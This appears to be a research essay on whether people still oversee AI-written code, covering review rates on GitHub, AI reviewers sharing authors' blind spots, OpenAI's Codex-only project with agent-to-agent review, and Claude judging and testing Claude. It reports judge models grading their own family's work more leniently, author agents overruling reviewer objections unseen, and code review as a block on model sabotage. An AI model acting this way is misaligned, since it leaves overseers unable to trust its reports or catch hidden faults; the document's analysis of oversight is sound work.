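| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

AI was the only recorded reviewer for nearly a quarter of all the agents' pull requests, and for 59% of those that had any review. People visibly took part in reviewing only 16% of all the pull requests.

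The comparison within shared repositories is less alarming, because people took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. The low rate of human review in those projects is therefore not specific to AI-written code. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Such a comment shows that somebody was directing the work, but not that they had read the code.

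A missing review doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a person can read a change and merge it without commenting. But *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of what appears to be the same set of 33,596 pull requests. If 61.4% had no recorded review, then at least

71.5% + 61.4% − 100% = 32.9%

entered a codebase without one. Decisions could also be quick. Half of the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex that reached a decision did so in under an hour.

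Review habits seem to have changed since these data were collected. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. The early willingness to merge agents' work without human review may have been temporary.

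That conclusion depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the same study, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues don't choose between these interpretations. For oversight of the agent, the developer's review should count, since a person has seen what the agent did. But a developer who misunderstood the task is unlikely to notice the same misunderstanding in the agent's code.

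Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be right if more pull requests now get a review but each review is less thorough.

Recent review rates still vary a lot between projects. Amplifying (2026) sampled 120 pull requests by GitHub's agent Copilot, merged in August 2026 or just before, and found that 64.2% had a human reviewer other than the author. The rate was 80.5% in company-owned or somewhat popular repositories. Projects merged half of the unreviewed pull requests within about 12 minutes. The sample is too small to establish a trend, but it suggests that projects still merge some of the agent's code without review.

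### AI reviewing AI

The number of AI agents' pull requests that received comments from AI reviewers grew from about a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third, according to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026). The researchers identified 2,830,284 agents' pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026, and at least one AI reviewer had commented on 248,641 (8.8%) of them. The review counts are lower bounds, because the researchers could recognise only reviewers that left a known signature. They also could not tell whether a person had reviewed the same pull request.

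Their 8.8% is far below the share in Duma and colleagues' data, where AI reviewed about 35% of agents' pull requests. The most likely reason is that Duma and colleagues studied popular repositories, which more often have a review bot. In March 2026, GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that Copilot did more than one in five of all code reviews on the site, including reviews of human-written code. In *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*, Tianzhou (2026) reports that AI assistants did 60% of reviews by bots, a figure that excludes reviews by humans.

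In most of the cases that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found (208,145), the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Copilot accounted for most of these. In contrast, another company's product reviewed nearly all of the Claude Code pull requests that had an AI review. A product reviewing its own code might miss the same problems it missed when writing it. Using a different product doesn't guarantee a different model, since several products may run on the same model, though a single product may also use more than one. Gorbett and colleagues found a small gain from pairing models of different families, so even a different model may not help much.

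Developers reject most of what the bots suggest. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers accepted 36.4% of reviews from CodeRabbit, a widely used review bot, started a discussion over another 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. Common reasons for rejection were that the suggestion was invalid or did not fit the project's way of working. The acceptance rate has been rising. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, found that developers adopted human reviewers' suggestions more often than AI agents' suggestions. The agents' suggestions, when adopted, tended to increase the code's length and complexity more than human ones did.

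A review bot can be worth having even if developers accept only a third of its reviews, since it costs little and some of those reviews will catch real faults. But somebody has to sort the good comments from the bad, which takes up the attention that AI review is supposed to save.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.20% of the 281 pull requests on which only bots had commented, against 68.37% of the 1,176 on which only people had. The researchers then read the bots' comments on the 98 bot-only pull requests that projects had closed without merging. In 60% of these, fewer than a third of the comments raised anything important, such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem. They conclude that noisy comments contribute to pull requests being abandoned. That may be so, but some pull requests could also lack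 human comments because people are unlikely to review work they don't intend to merge.

The bots in that study commented but never approved or rejected anything on their own. Chowdhury and colleagues compared their results with an industry report that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is switched on. That figure doesn't show that the bots reviewed the code well.

All these studies measure what developers did with bots' comments. The number of faults the bots missed matters more for oversight, and acceptance rates don't measure it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest planting known faults in realistic pull requests and having different reviewers look for them. This would also show whether an author and a reviewer that use the same model miss the same faults.

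### AI-written software that uses AI

Researchers have counted very little at depth 2 and above. A trace on GitHub shows who wrote a commit but not what the program does, so an agent-written web form and an agent-written chatbot would look the same in all the adoption figures above.

The nearest figure comes from Robbes and colleagues, who in February 2026 found files that configure agents in 12.08% of the projects they searched. Some set permissions, such as what an agent may do without asking. Others describe the project, its conventions and its test commands in plain language, and the harness automatically adds these files to the model's instructions. Agents sometimes write the files themselves. One agent's text then shapes how later agents write code, which puts the later code at depth 2.

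So agents had visibly done this in at most 12.08% of projects, and the actual share could be far lower. The files are short enough for a person to read, which makes this kind of nesting easier to oversee than most. But an error in one file can spread. If the shop's agent wrongly recorded that the 30-day return period starts on the order date, every later agent would begin with that mistake.

Bodkin and colleagues studied data on leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. In these projects, AI was helping to write AI software, though not necessarily programs that call a model. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, and under 30% for pull requests from accounts that run fleets of agents automatically. Human comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code fell to 36% of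 their early-2024 rate.

The last figure is consistent with less thorough reviews, but it probably overstates the decline. If AI writes longer code for the same task, comments per line will fall even if reviewers pay just as much attention to each change. The difference between ordinary AI-assisted work and the automated fleets is more worrying, because it suggests that human review holds up fairly well when a developer is involved in each change but drops sharply otherwise.

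Researchers could probably get a better count of depth 2 by searching agent-written commits for code that sends requests to a language model. The count would be a minimum, since it would miss private software and undisclosed agents. At depth 3, where products such as Sierra's Ghostwriter build and test other agents, much of the work happens inside companies and leaves no public trace.

### The million unreviewed lines

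After an unnamed financial company began using the coding tool Cursor, its output rose from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000, creating a backlog of a million lines that "needed to be reviewed". The story, now often used to illustrate how AI affects human review, comes from an April 2026 New York Times report by Mike Isaac and Erin Griffith, available in full as The Star's *The Big Bang* (2026).

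The only source given for these numbers is Joni Klippert, chief executive of StackHawk, a security start-up that was working with the company. Klippert was in a position to know, but also has a business interest in the problem. The numbers are at least consistent with each other, since an extra 225,000 lines a month would add up to a million in about four and a half months if none were reviewed. The report doesn't say that the company had released the code. A backlog could mean that the company still required review and had fallen behind, which is a different failure from releasing unchecked code.

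Retellings have left out some of these details. In June 2026 the Chinese outlet Huxiu published *AI太会写代码，人类已经审不过来了* ("AI is too good at writing code, and humans can't keep up with reviewing it"). The article opens at three in the morning with AI still adding code at a "fintech company", puts the backlog at more than a million lines and doesn't mention StackHawk. The story is best treated as one supplier's account of one customer.

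### From writing code to releasing it

Much stronger evidence for a bottleneck of this kind comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The researchers used Microsoft's internal data to see when each developer first adopted an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because by the time of adoption many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

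AI tools increased output less at each later stage of software development. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases.

The paper explains this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing. How much the gains shrink depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The estimate is 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

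Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where C is the amount of code and H is human effort. (The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.) Start with C and H both equal to 1, so that Y is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by 17 raises output by 26%, and so would an unlimited supply, because the first term is by then almost zero and human effort sets the limit.

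The researchers inferred the human bottleneck from this pattern and did not observe people reviewing code. Some of the extra lines may have been experiments or padding that nobody meant to release. But the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a similar pattern in data from CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests software. Across 28 million runs, activity rose sharply on the side branches where developers try things out, while the flow of changes into the main version stayed flat or fell.

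A bottleneck is partly good for human oversight, because it suggests that people still check much AI-written code before it reaches the public. But it also gives companies a strong reason to remove those people, since a firm with 17 times as much code and only 1.3 times as many releases will want to fix whatever is slowing the releases. In the New York Times report, Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the glut of code by pointing to their AI review agents. Sachin Kamdar, co-founder of the start-up Elvex, instead required a person to review all of its code, because otherwise nobody would understand a fault well enough to fix it.

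Code also needs attention after a project accepts it. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025 by people and by five coding agents, and tracked how much of the code survived and how often it changed. The agents' code changed more over time than the human-written code.

Frequent changes could mean that people had to repair faulty code, or that agents made changes so easy that developers kept revising code that already worked. The projects differed too, since agents did most of their work in repositories with very few stars, where code may change more often anyway. A count of changes also doesn't show whether a person made them after finding a problem or another agent made them without human review. The agents in the study are more than a year old, and code from today's much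 stronger models may last longer.

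## An OpenAI product with no hand-written code

The OpenAI team that made human review optional began in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that Codex, the company's coding agent, had to write every line of code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that five months later the repository had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. The team had grown from three engineers to seven, and the product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI. Lopopolo, who imposed the rule, estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

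In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a podcast interview from April 2026, Lopopolo recalled that the first month and a half of the project went ten times slower than ordinary programming. Whenever Codex failed at a task, the engineers worked out which tool or piece of information it lacked and had Codex build that first.

The product is itself an AI agent, for office work other than programming. In *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, an interview from May, Lopopolo said that about 250,000 of the million lines are Markdown, a plain-text format the team uses for documentation and instructions to models. One feature prompts users to say what matters in their work, such as how their department measures its business, and saves the answers for later tasks. Codex wrote the program, a model inside the program writes the saved instructions,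 and a model follows them in a later task, so the resulting behaviour is at depth 3.

### From prompt to release

Suppose a user reports that a button in the app does nothing. The table follows the repair through the process that Lopopolo describes.

| Stage | What Codex does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reads the team's instructions and the relevant documents | Describes the problem in a prompt |
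| Repair | Reproduces the fault in its own copy of the app, fixes it, tries the button again and records videos of the fault and the fix | Nothing |
| Review | Checks its own change, asks other agents for reviews and answers their comments | May comment |
| Merge | Repairs any failed builds and merges the change | May review it before or after; Codex asks for help if it needs a judgement |
| Release | Prepares the app | Must approve a smoke test and start the release |

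Lopopolo told the Latent Space hosts that a person has to approve a smoke test, a quick check that a program's main functions work, before the app goes out. He also said that people still review some changes, mostly after Codex has merged them, although Latent Space advertised the episode with the phrase "0% human review". The smoke test covers a whole release rather than a single change. At the average Lopopolo gives, 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, seven engineers would merge more than 120 in a week. If the team released weekly, one smoke test would be the only compulsory human check on all of them.

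People can also review an agent's plan before it starts work. In an April talk in London, also called *Harness Engineering* (2026), Lopopolo advised that a person should read and approve every line of such a plan, because an unread plan can contain instructions that nobody wants followed. But Lopopolo usually skips plans because "most of the time I'm never going to read it anyway". ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a summary of another interview, reports that the team does review complex plans for work that lasts weeks. That seems a sensible use of limited attention, since a mistake in a plan affects everything the agent does afterwards.

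### What the agents built for their own use

Codex also wrote most of the equipment with which it works:

- It wrote the first version of AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that every Codex session receives. A long version crowded out the task itself and soon went out of date, so the team cut the file to about 100 lines that tell the agent where to look for more.
- It wrote the tests and the linters, which are programs that check code against fixed rules. These rules limit which parts of the app may depend on which others, and how long a file may be. When code breaks a rule, the error message tells the agent how to repair it.
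- It wrote the evaluation harnesses, the programs that run evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves).
- It defined the dashboards that show whether the running app is healthy, and it responds to the alerts.
- A "doc-gardening" agent looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them. Other agents look for untidy code and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

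Human judgement enters this system mainly as written rules. When the app failed because a network request could wait forever, Lopopolo asked Codex to add a time limit and to change the documentation to require one for every network request. Both the agents that write code and the agents that review it read the rule. One of the podcast's hosts objected that such a rule then applies everywhere, including in cases its author never considered. Lopopolo replied that the agents' prompts allow them to push back.

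Linters are the easiest of these tools to oversee, even though Codex wrote them. A linter returns the same result for the same code every time, and a person can test it by running it on code that should fail. An AI reviewer with the same rule in its instructions may apply it inconsistently.

### Code for agents to read

The team organises the code primarily so that future runs of Codex can understand it, and only secondarily for human readers. An agent can use only the information it can reach while it runs, so Codex can't take account of a decision that engineers made in a chat thread until someone records it in the repository. The team favours "boring" technologies that are common in models' training data. It sometimes has Codex rewrite part of an outside library so that the agent can inspect and change all of that code. Lopopolo accepts code that doesn't suit human taste if it is correct,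 maintainable and clear to later agents.

Much of this would help human readers too, since new engineers like to find decisions written down and one standard way of doing each job. But there is an enormous amount to read, and it changes quickly. The app consists of at least 500 separate packages, a structure that Lopopolo compares to that of an organisation with 10,000 engineers. Lopopolo admits to often losing track of the state of the code. When a colleague replaced the tool through which Codex operates the app, Lopopolo didn't notice for about three weeks, because Codex carried on working. The team now meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to tell one another what has changed.

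Another story from the podcast shows that the team is willing to give up a way of checking Codex's work. After some early users found the app slow, an engineer spent an afternoon with Codex building a viewer that displayed a recording of what the app had been doing. Lopopolo now thinks this was a mistake that "kept [the engineer] in the loop unnecessarily", since Codex could have read the recording directly and explained the problem in minutes. But the viewer would let the engineer find out if Codex's explanation was wrong, as Claude's was when it blamed the wrong function at Trail of Bits.

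### Agents reviewing agents

At first the engineers reviewed the code themselves, and pull requests piled up. So the team sorted its review comments by the reviewer's role, such as front-end architect or reliability engineer, and wrote down the rules behind them. An agent for each role now examines every new version of a change written by another agent. With this agent-to-agent review, no person has to read the code.

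The agent that wrote the change must respond to each comment but may accept, postpone or reject it. In an early version, it accepted every comment, and some changes never reached a final version. The team therefore told the reviewers to favour merging and to report only problems above a certain severity. This is reasonable because developers reject many comments from review bots as unhelpful. But it means an agent can overrule a correct objection to its own work without any person seeing the exchange.

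AI review is also standard elsewhere in OpenAI. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI researcher Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews all of the company's internal pull requests and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The same Codex model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz named over-reliance on the reviewer as a risk. Positive reactions, like the acceptance rates for other review bots, don't show how many faults the reviewer misses.

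An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that the two are the same model. Suppose an agent submits 100 faulty changes. An independent reviewer that catches 80% of faults lets 20 through. Now suppose that the reviewer shares the author's blind spot on half of the faults:

- It misses all 50 faults in the blind spot.
- It catches 80% of the other 50, which is 40, and misses 10.
- In total, 60 faulty changes get through, three times as many as before.

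If *c* is the share of faults that the reviewer catches outside the blind spot and *b* is the share inside it, the number that get through is

100 × [1 − *c*(1 − *b*)] = 100 × [1 − 0.8 × 0.5] = 60.

Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot hardly helps. It would catch eight of the ten visible faults that the first one missed, leaving 52, and adding more such reviewers could never get the total below 50. A checker that caught only half of all faults would help more if its mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's, because it would cut the 60 to 30.

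The example assumes that the 80% applies only to faults outside the blind spot. If OpenAI tested its reviewer on faults made by Codex and the reviewer caught 80%, that figure would already account for the blind spot, and 20 faults would get through. A score from tests on human-written faults could be badly misleading.

### How often models make the same mistakes

None of these studies measured how much Codex's blind spots when reviewing code overlap with its blind spots when writing it, but several found that even different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between models that were more accurate. So better models make fewer mistakes, but the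 mistakes that remain may be harder for another good model to catch. Some of this agreement may be benign, as the paper acknowledges, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth and accurate models may choose those more often.

Two studies from 2026 found that the errors of different AI models overlap very strongly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but it was often outvoted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters,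 taken from earlier research on different questions.

Both figures are far higher than the correlation of about 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues found for true and false statements, so the size of the overlap depends on the task and on how researchers measure it. Multiple-choice questions offer few ways to be wrong, and forecasters who all call an event unlikely will all be wrong if it happens. Code can go wrong in many more ways. None of these numbers should replace the 50% in the example, but they make it hard to defend the assumption that AI reviewers are independent.

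Models may also overrate work that resembles their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to theirs. In code review, a similar bias could make a model lenient about faults it can detect.

OpenAI's team gives the reviewers the same documents as the author, which adds another source of shared error. If the returns shop's documents contained the wrong date rule, the reviewer might even object to code that got the date right. Switching to another company's model for review would not help, because it would read the same documents.

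### The case for correcting faults later

Lopopolo defends this approach by arguing that human attention has become the scarce resource. When agents produce changes much faster than people can read them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo says the same policy would be irresponsible in a project where changes arrive slowly. People should spend their time finding out why a kind of fault occurs and writing a rule against it, which linters and tests then enforce on every later change.

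Engineers' time for review is scarce. A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. If a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour (a generous guess for unfamiliar code), one pull request takes an hour and 40 minutes. At 3.5 pull requests a day, an engineer who reviewed everything would spend almost six hours a day on review and have little time for other work.

Some evidence also suggests that corrections take little work. The team's designer had Codex build a feature for scheduling tasks, and part of the scheduler ended up in the user interface code, where it didn't belong. The team threw the change away, and the designer's later experiments used an interface with no backend. But that correction depended on an engineer looking at the code and disliking it, which happens less often as people read less of the code.

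Relying on quick corrections also requires that a fault does no lasting harm before someone notices it. That was mostly a fair assumption for a new app with internal users and a few outside testers, but it is less safe for the parts that handle passwords. To let the agent read messages in Slack, the team first had to build a way for it to request credentials stored on the user's computer. If a faulty change to that code led to a stolen password, the team could undo the change within minutes but not the theft.

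The longer-term worry is that the code will slowly lose its structure. Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday clearing up what they called "AI slop", until they handed most of this work to the cleaning agents. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how well the design of a system written entirely by agents will last over years.

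### Whether the app does what it should

Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, responded to Lopopolo's post in *Harness Engineering*. Böckeler pointed out that the measures described in the post all serve the long-term quality of the code, and that "verification of functionality and behaviour" was missing. That verification matters because a program can be tidy and still do the wrong thing. Böckeler also noted that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code.

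Böckeler's criticism is slightly too strong, because the post describes Codex operating the app to confirm that a fix works. But Codex is then checking its own repair, and Lopopolo's London talk two months later largely supports Böckeler. When the team first came to release the app, the agents were weak at testing the finished product, because nobody had written down what to test or given them the tools to do it.

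A new engineer, previously a product manager, noticed that the repository contained no description of the app's features. Codex read the code and wrote one for people to review. Agents now run the app constantly and check that the main tasks work, so people do less smoke testing by hand before a release.

This is an improvement, but a description drawn from the code will include the code's mistakes, and tests based on that description will still pass, as the returns shop's tests did. A person who knows what the app is supposed to do could catch such mistakes when reviewing the description. This review is therefore more valuable than most, and the team should be slow to automate it.

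None of the team's accounts says how many faults reached users, which would be the most direct answer to Böckeler.

### Faster work and less steering

The team's output kept growing after February. Lopopolo told Latent Space that it rose from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day in December to between five and ten in January, after OpenAI released a better model. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reported in June that output had risen twentyfold, from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week. The starting figure must be wrong, because at 3.5 a week even seven engineers would have merged only about 540 pull requests in five months, not 1,500. If the original rate was 3.5 a day, or 17.5 in a five-day week, the increase was fourfold.

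Seventy changes a week is 14 per working day. If the changes stayed the same size, reading them at 400 lines an hour would take each engineer over 23 hours a day.

Part of the increase came from Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task on a project board and restarts it if it crashes. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* that some OpenAI teams merged six times as many pull requests in their first three weeks using Symphony. Agents can also add tasks to the board, and other agents often pick these up. So a person no longer always carries out the first stage in the table, describing the problem.

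Symphony solved the problem that engineers could manage only three to five Codex sessions at once before they forgot what each one was doing. But engineers using Symphony can no longer correct an agent partway through a task. They see the result, often with a video of the feature working, and decide whether it is good enough. If it isn't, Symphony discards the whole change and starts again. Engineers still work directly with Codex on problems that are ambiguous or need expert judgement.

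How well this works depends on the tests and rules around the agents. In frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, one of Symphony's creators describes trying it on a simple to-do app without such tests and rules. One agent kept requesting new features, and the agents that built them constantly broke one another's work. Companies that try to match OpenAI's speed without its months of preparation would probably have similar problems.

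### Codex models that helped to build Codex

OpenAI has also used Codex to help develop the models themselves. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called the new model the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions to find faults in the model's training, manage its release and interpret its test results. Codex also helped engineers adapt the harness the new model would run in.

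The phrase "creating itself" suggests more autonomy than the examples show. Researchers and engineers chose the questions and used Codex to answer them, and earlier versions helped with later ones. The announcement doesn't say how much of the work people checked or how much longer it would have taken without Codex.

Some of this work could improve oversight. Codex built applications that let researchers see how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models. People might not have had time to build these applications themselves. But a fault in one of them could hide the change that researchers were looking for.

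In another case, a researcher wanted to know how much more the new model got done each time it responded to a user. The model wrote a few simple programs that searched the records of its own sessions for signs of progress, requests for clarification, and happy or unhappy replies. It ran them on all the records and reported that people were happier with it. The model was measuring its own success, but with lists of text patterns that the researcher could read and test on a few conversations. The summary that Codex gave a data scientist on the same project is harder to check, because it condensed thousands of data points in under three minutes.

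## Claude's part in building and testing Claude

At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, reviews it, grades the work of other Claude models and researches how to control AI. In early 2026 it also repaired the software that tests Claude for dangerous behaviour. Most of the figures come from Anthropic's June 2026 essay on AI that builds itself. They are the company's measurements of its own product, but it published them with important caveats.

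### How much of the code Claude writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments, while the 80% figure counts only lines that went into production. Anthropic gives no separate figure for the programs that train and test models.

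The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat smaller.

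For oversight, it matters less that the number of lines of code may be a poor measure of the author's achievement. A reviewer has to read each line whether or not it was worth writing, so the count is a reasonable measure of the reviewer's workload.

The two figures also suggest that people write much less than a fifth of the code. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and 800 in 2026, and Claude wrote 80% of the 800, the other 160 lines would still exceed the engineer's entire output in 2024. It seems unlikely that engineers now type more than they used to. Anthropic acknowledges that its labels miss some of Claude's work and that the remaining lines include automatically generated code. (The calculation is rough, because it applies a company-wide share to a typical engineer.)

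### Eight hours of reading a day

Suppose that in 2024 an engineer spent one hour a day reading colleagues' code before it entered the codebase. If everybody now merges eight times as much and people read no faster, the same care takes

1 hour × 8 = 8 hours

a day. That leaves no time for anything else, including telling Claude what to write. An engineer who still reads for only an hour gets through an eighth of the code.

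The real burden could be larger. When a person writes code and a colleague reviews it, two people know what it does, so code that Claude writes needs a second human reader to match that. Reading the 80% that Claude writes a second time adds 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 hours, for a total of 14.4 hours.

It could also be smaller, because some changes need little attention. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Spending ten minutes on each fix would take more than 133 hours, but if many follow the same pattern, a reviewer may only need to check the pattern and a sample.

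Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If human review makes up a share *r* of the original work, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*)

times faster. Take *r* as 20%, an invented figure, and *s* as 8. The whole process then becomes 1/(0.2 + 0.1) = 3.3 times faster. Even if everything except review took no time at all, the gain could not exceed five.

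Working faster can also leave engineers with less understanding of their own work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is a single anonymous remark, but the employee otherwise found that the automation worked better and faster than they could.

### Claude as code reviewer

Anthropic's automated reviewer checks each proposed code change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it can merge. The company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and found that a Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached users.

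That is a gain, since all of these bugs had got past any checks in place at the time. But Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. The company describes the bugs as mistakes that its engineers missed, which suggests that people wrote much of the faulty code. Claude may be worse at reviewing code that Claude wrote, because author and reviewer can share blind spots.

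A third is also not much compared with the growth in code. Suppose faults increase in proportion to the number of lines, which is plausible if Claude's code is about as good as people's, as many Anthropic staff believe. Eight times as much code with a third of the faults removed leaves

8 × ⅔ = 5.3

times as many faults as before. To keep the number constant, the reviewer would have to catch seven out of eight.

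The analysis could include only faults that somebody noticed. Users complain when a website stops working, but a fault in a program that tests models might make a dangerous model look safe without visibly breaking anything. The finding about claude.ai is therefore weak evidence about how well Claude would protect the code that matters most for oversight.

Code review also has to stop sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists pull request reviews among its "blocking interventions" for models used inside the company, alongside sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment. A reviewer that finds a third of honest mistakes might find a larger or smaller share of the faults a model had tried to hide.

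### Claude as judge

Anthropic measures how well Claude Code works by having another Claude model judge its sessions. A session counts as a success if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Much of this improvement is probably real, but the measure relies on people's corrections, and people can correct only the mistakes they notice. If engineers read less of the code because there is too much of it, they will make fewer corrections, and the success rate may rise even if the code has not improved.

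In another study, Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project. The company took sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

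Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, against 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025. But the researchers had chosen badly in these cases, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. Anthropic accepts that this was not a like-for-like comparison and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The models won only about 20% of those comparisons.

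Neither figure shows who would do better over a whole project, because that depends on how often researchers go astray. If they do so at a share *f* of decisions, and the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, the model's overall success rate is

0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*).

This reaches 50% when *f* is about 0.68. So Mythos Preview would usually have the better idea only if researchers went wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions. That seems unlikely for skilled researchers, but the rise from 51% to 64% in about five months is evidence that the models were improving.

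The second set of moments also tested the judge for bias. A judge that always preferred Claude's ideas would have preferred them there too, so the 20% rules out a very strong bias but not a modest one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it, reports that the model graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first model to do so since Claude Opus 4.7. If this bias can disappear in one model and return in another, Anthropic needs to measure it again for each new judge.

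A judge is more trustworthy when it can compare a model's answer with a known correct one. The same card describes CoBench, a test that gives a model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date. The model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved, and another model compares its answer with the cause they found. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it treats Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model can't. A lenient judge would be a safer error here, because it would make the model look more capable and therefore more dangerous. Leniency is riskier when the judge is looking for bad behaviour, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

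Anthropic also used an AI model's assessments in training Claude Opus 4.6, which is one way the assessing model's traits can pass to another model.

### Claude as safety researcher

In April 2026, Anthropic published what it called the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from beginning to end. Several agents worked on an AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters for oversight because people may one day have to supervise models that are better than they are at the task.

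The experiment measured success on a scale between two reference points. The bottom was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the top was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The score is

(result − bottom) / (top − bottom).

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong one, trained on correct answers, gets 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's supervision recovers half the gap.

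Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week, while Anthropic reports that the agents recovered 97%. In the invented example, the people would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

The agents also worked far more hours, 800 in total compared with about 80 for two people working a 40-hour week. But the agents' computing cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so the approach looks cheap even if it needs ten times as much labour.

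People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. This made the agents' work possible, because they could try an idea, see the score and try again. Scoring was possible only because somebody already knew the correct answers. If people really needed a weak model to supervise one that knew more than they did, nobody would have an answer key, and neither people nor agents could tell whether a method had recovered 97% of the gap or 23%.

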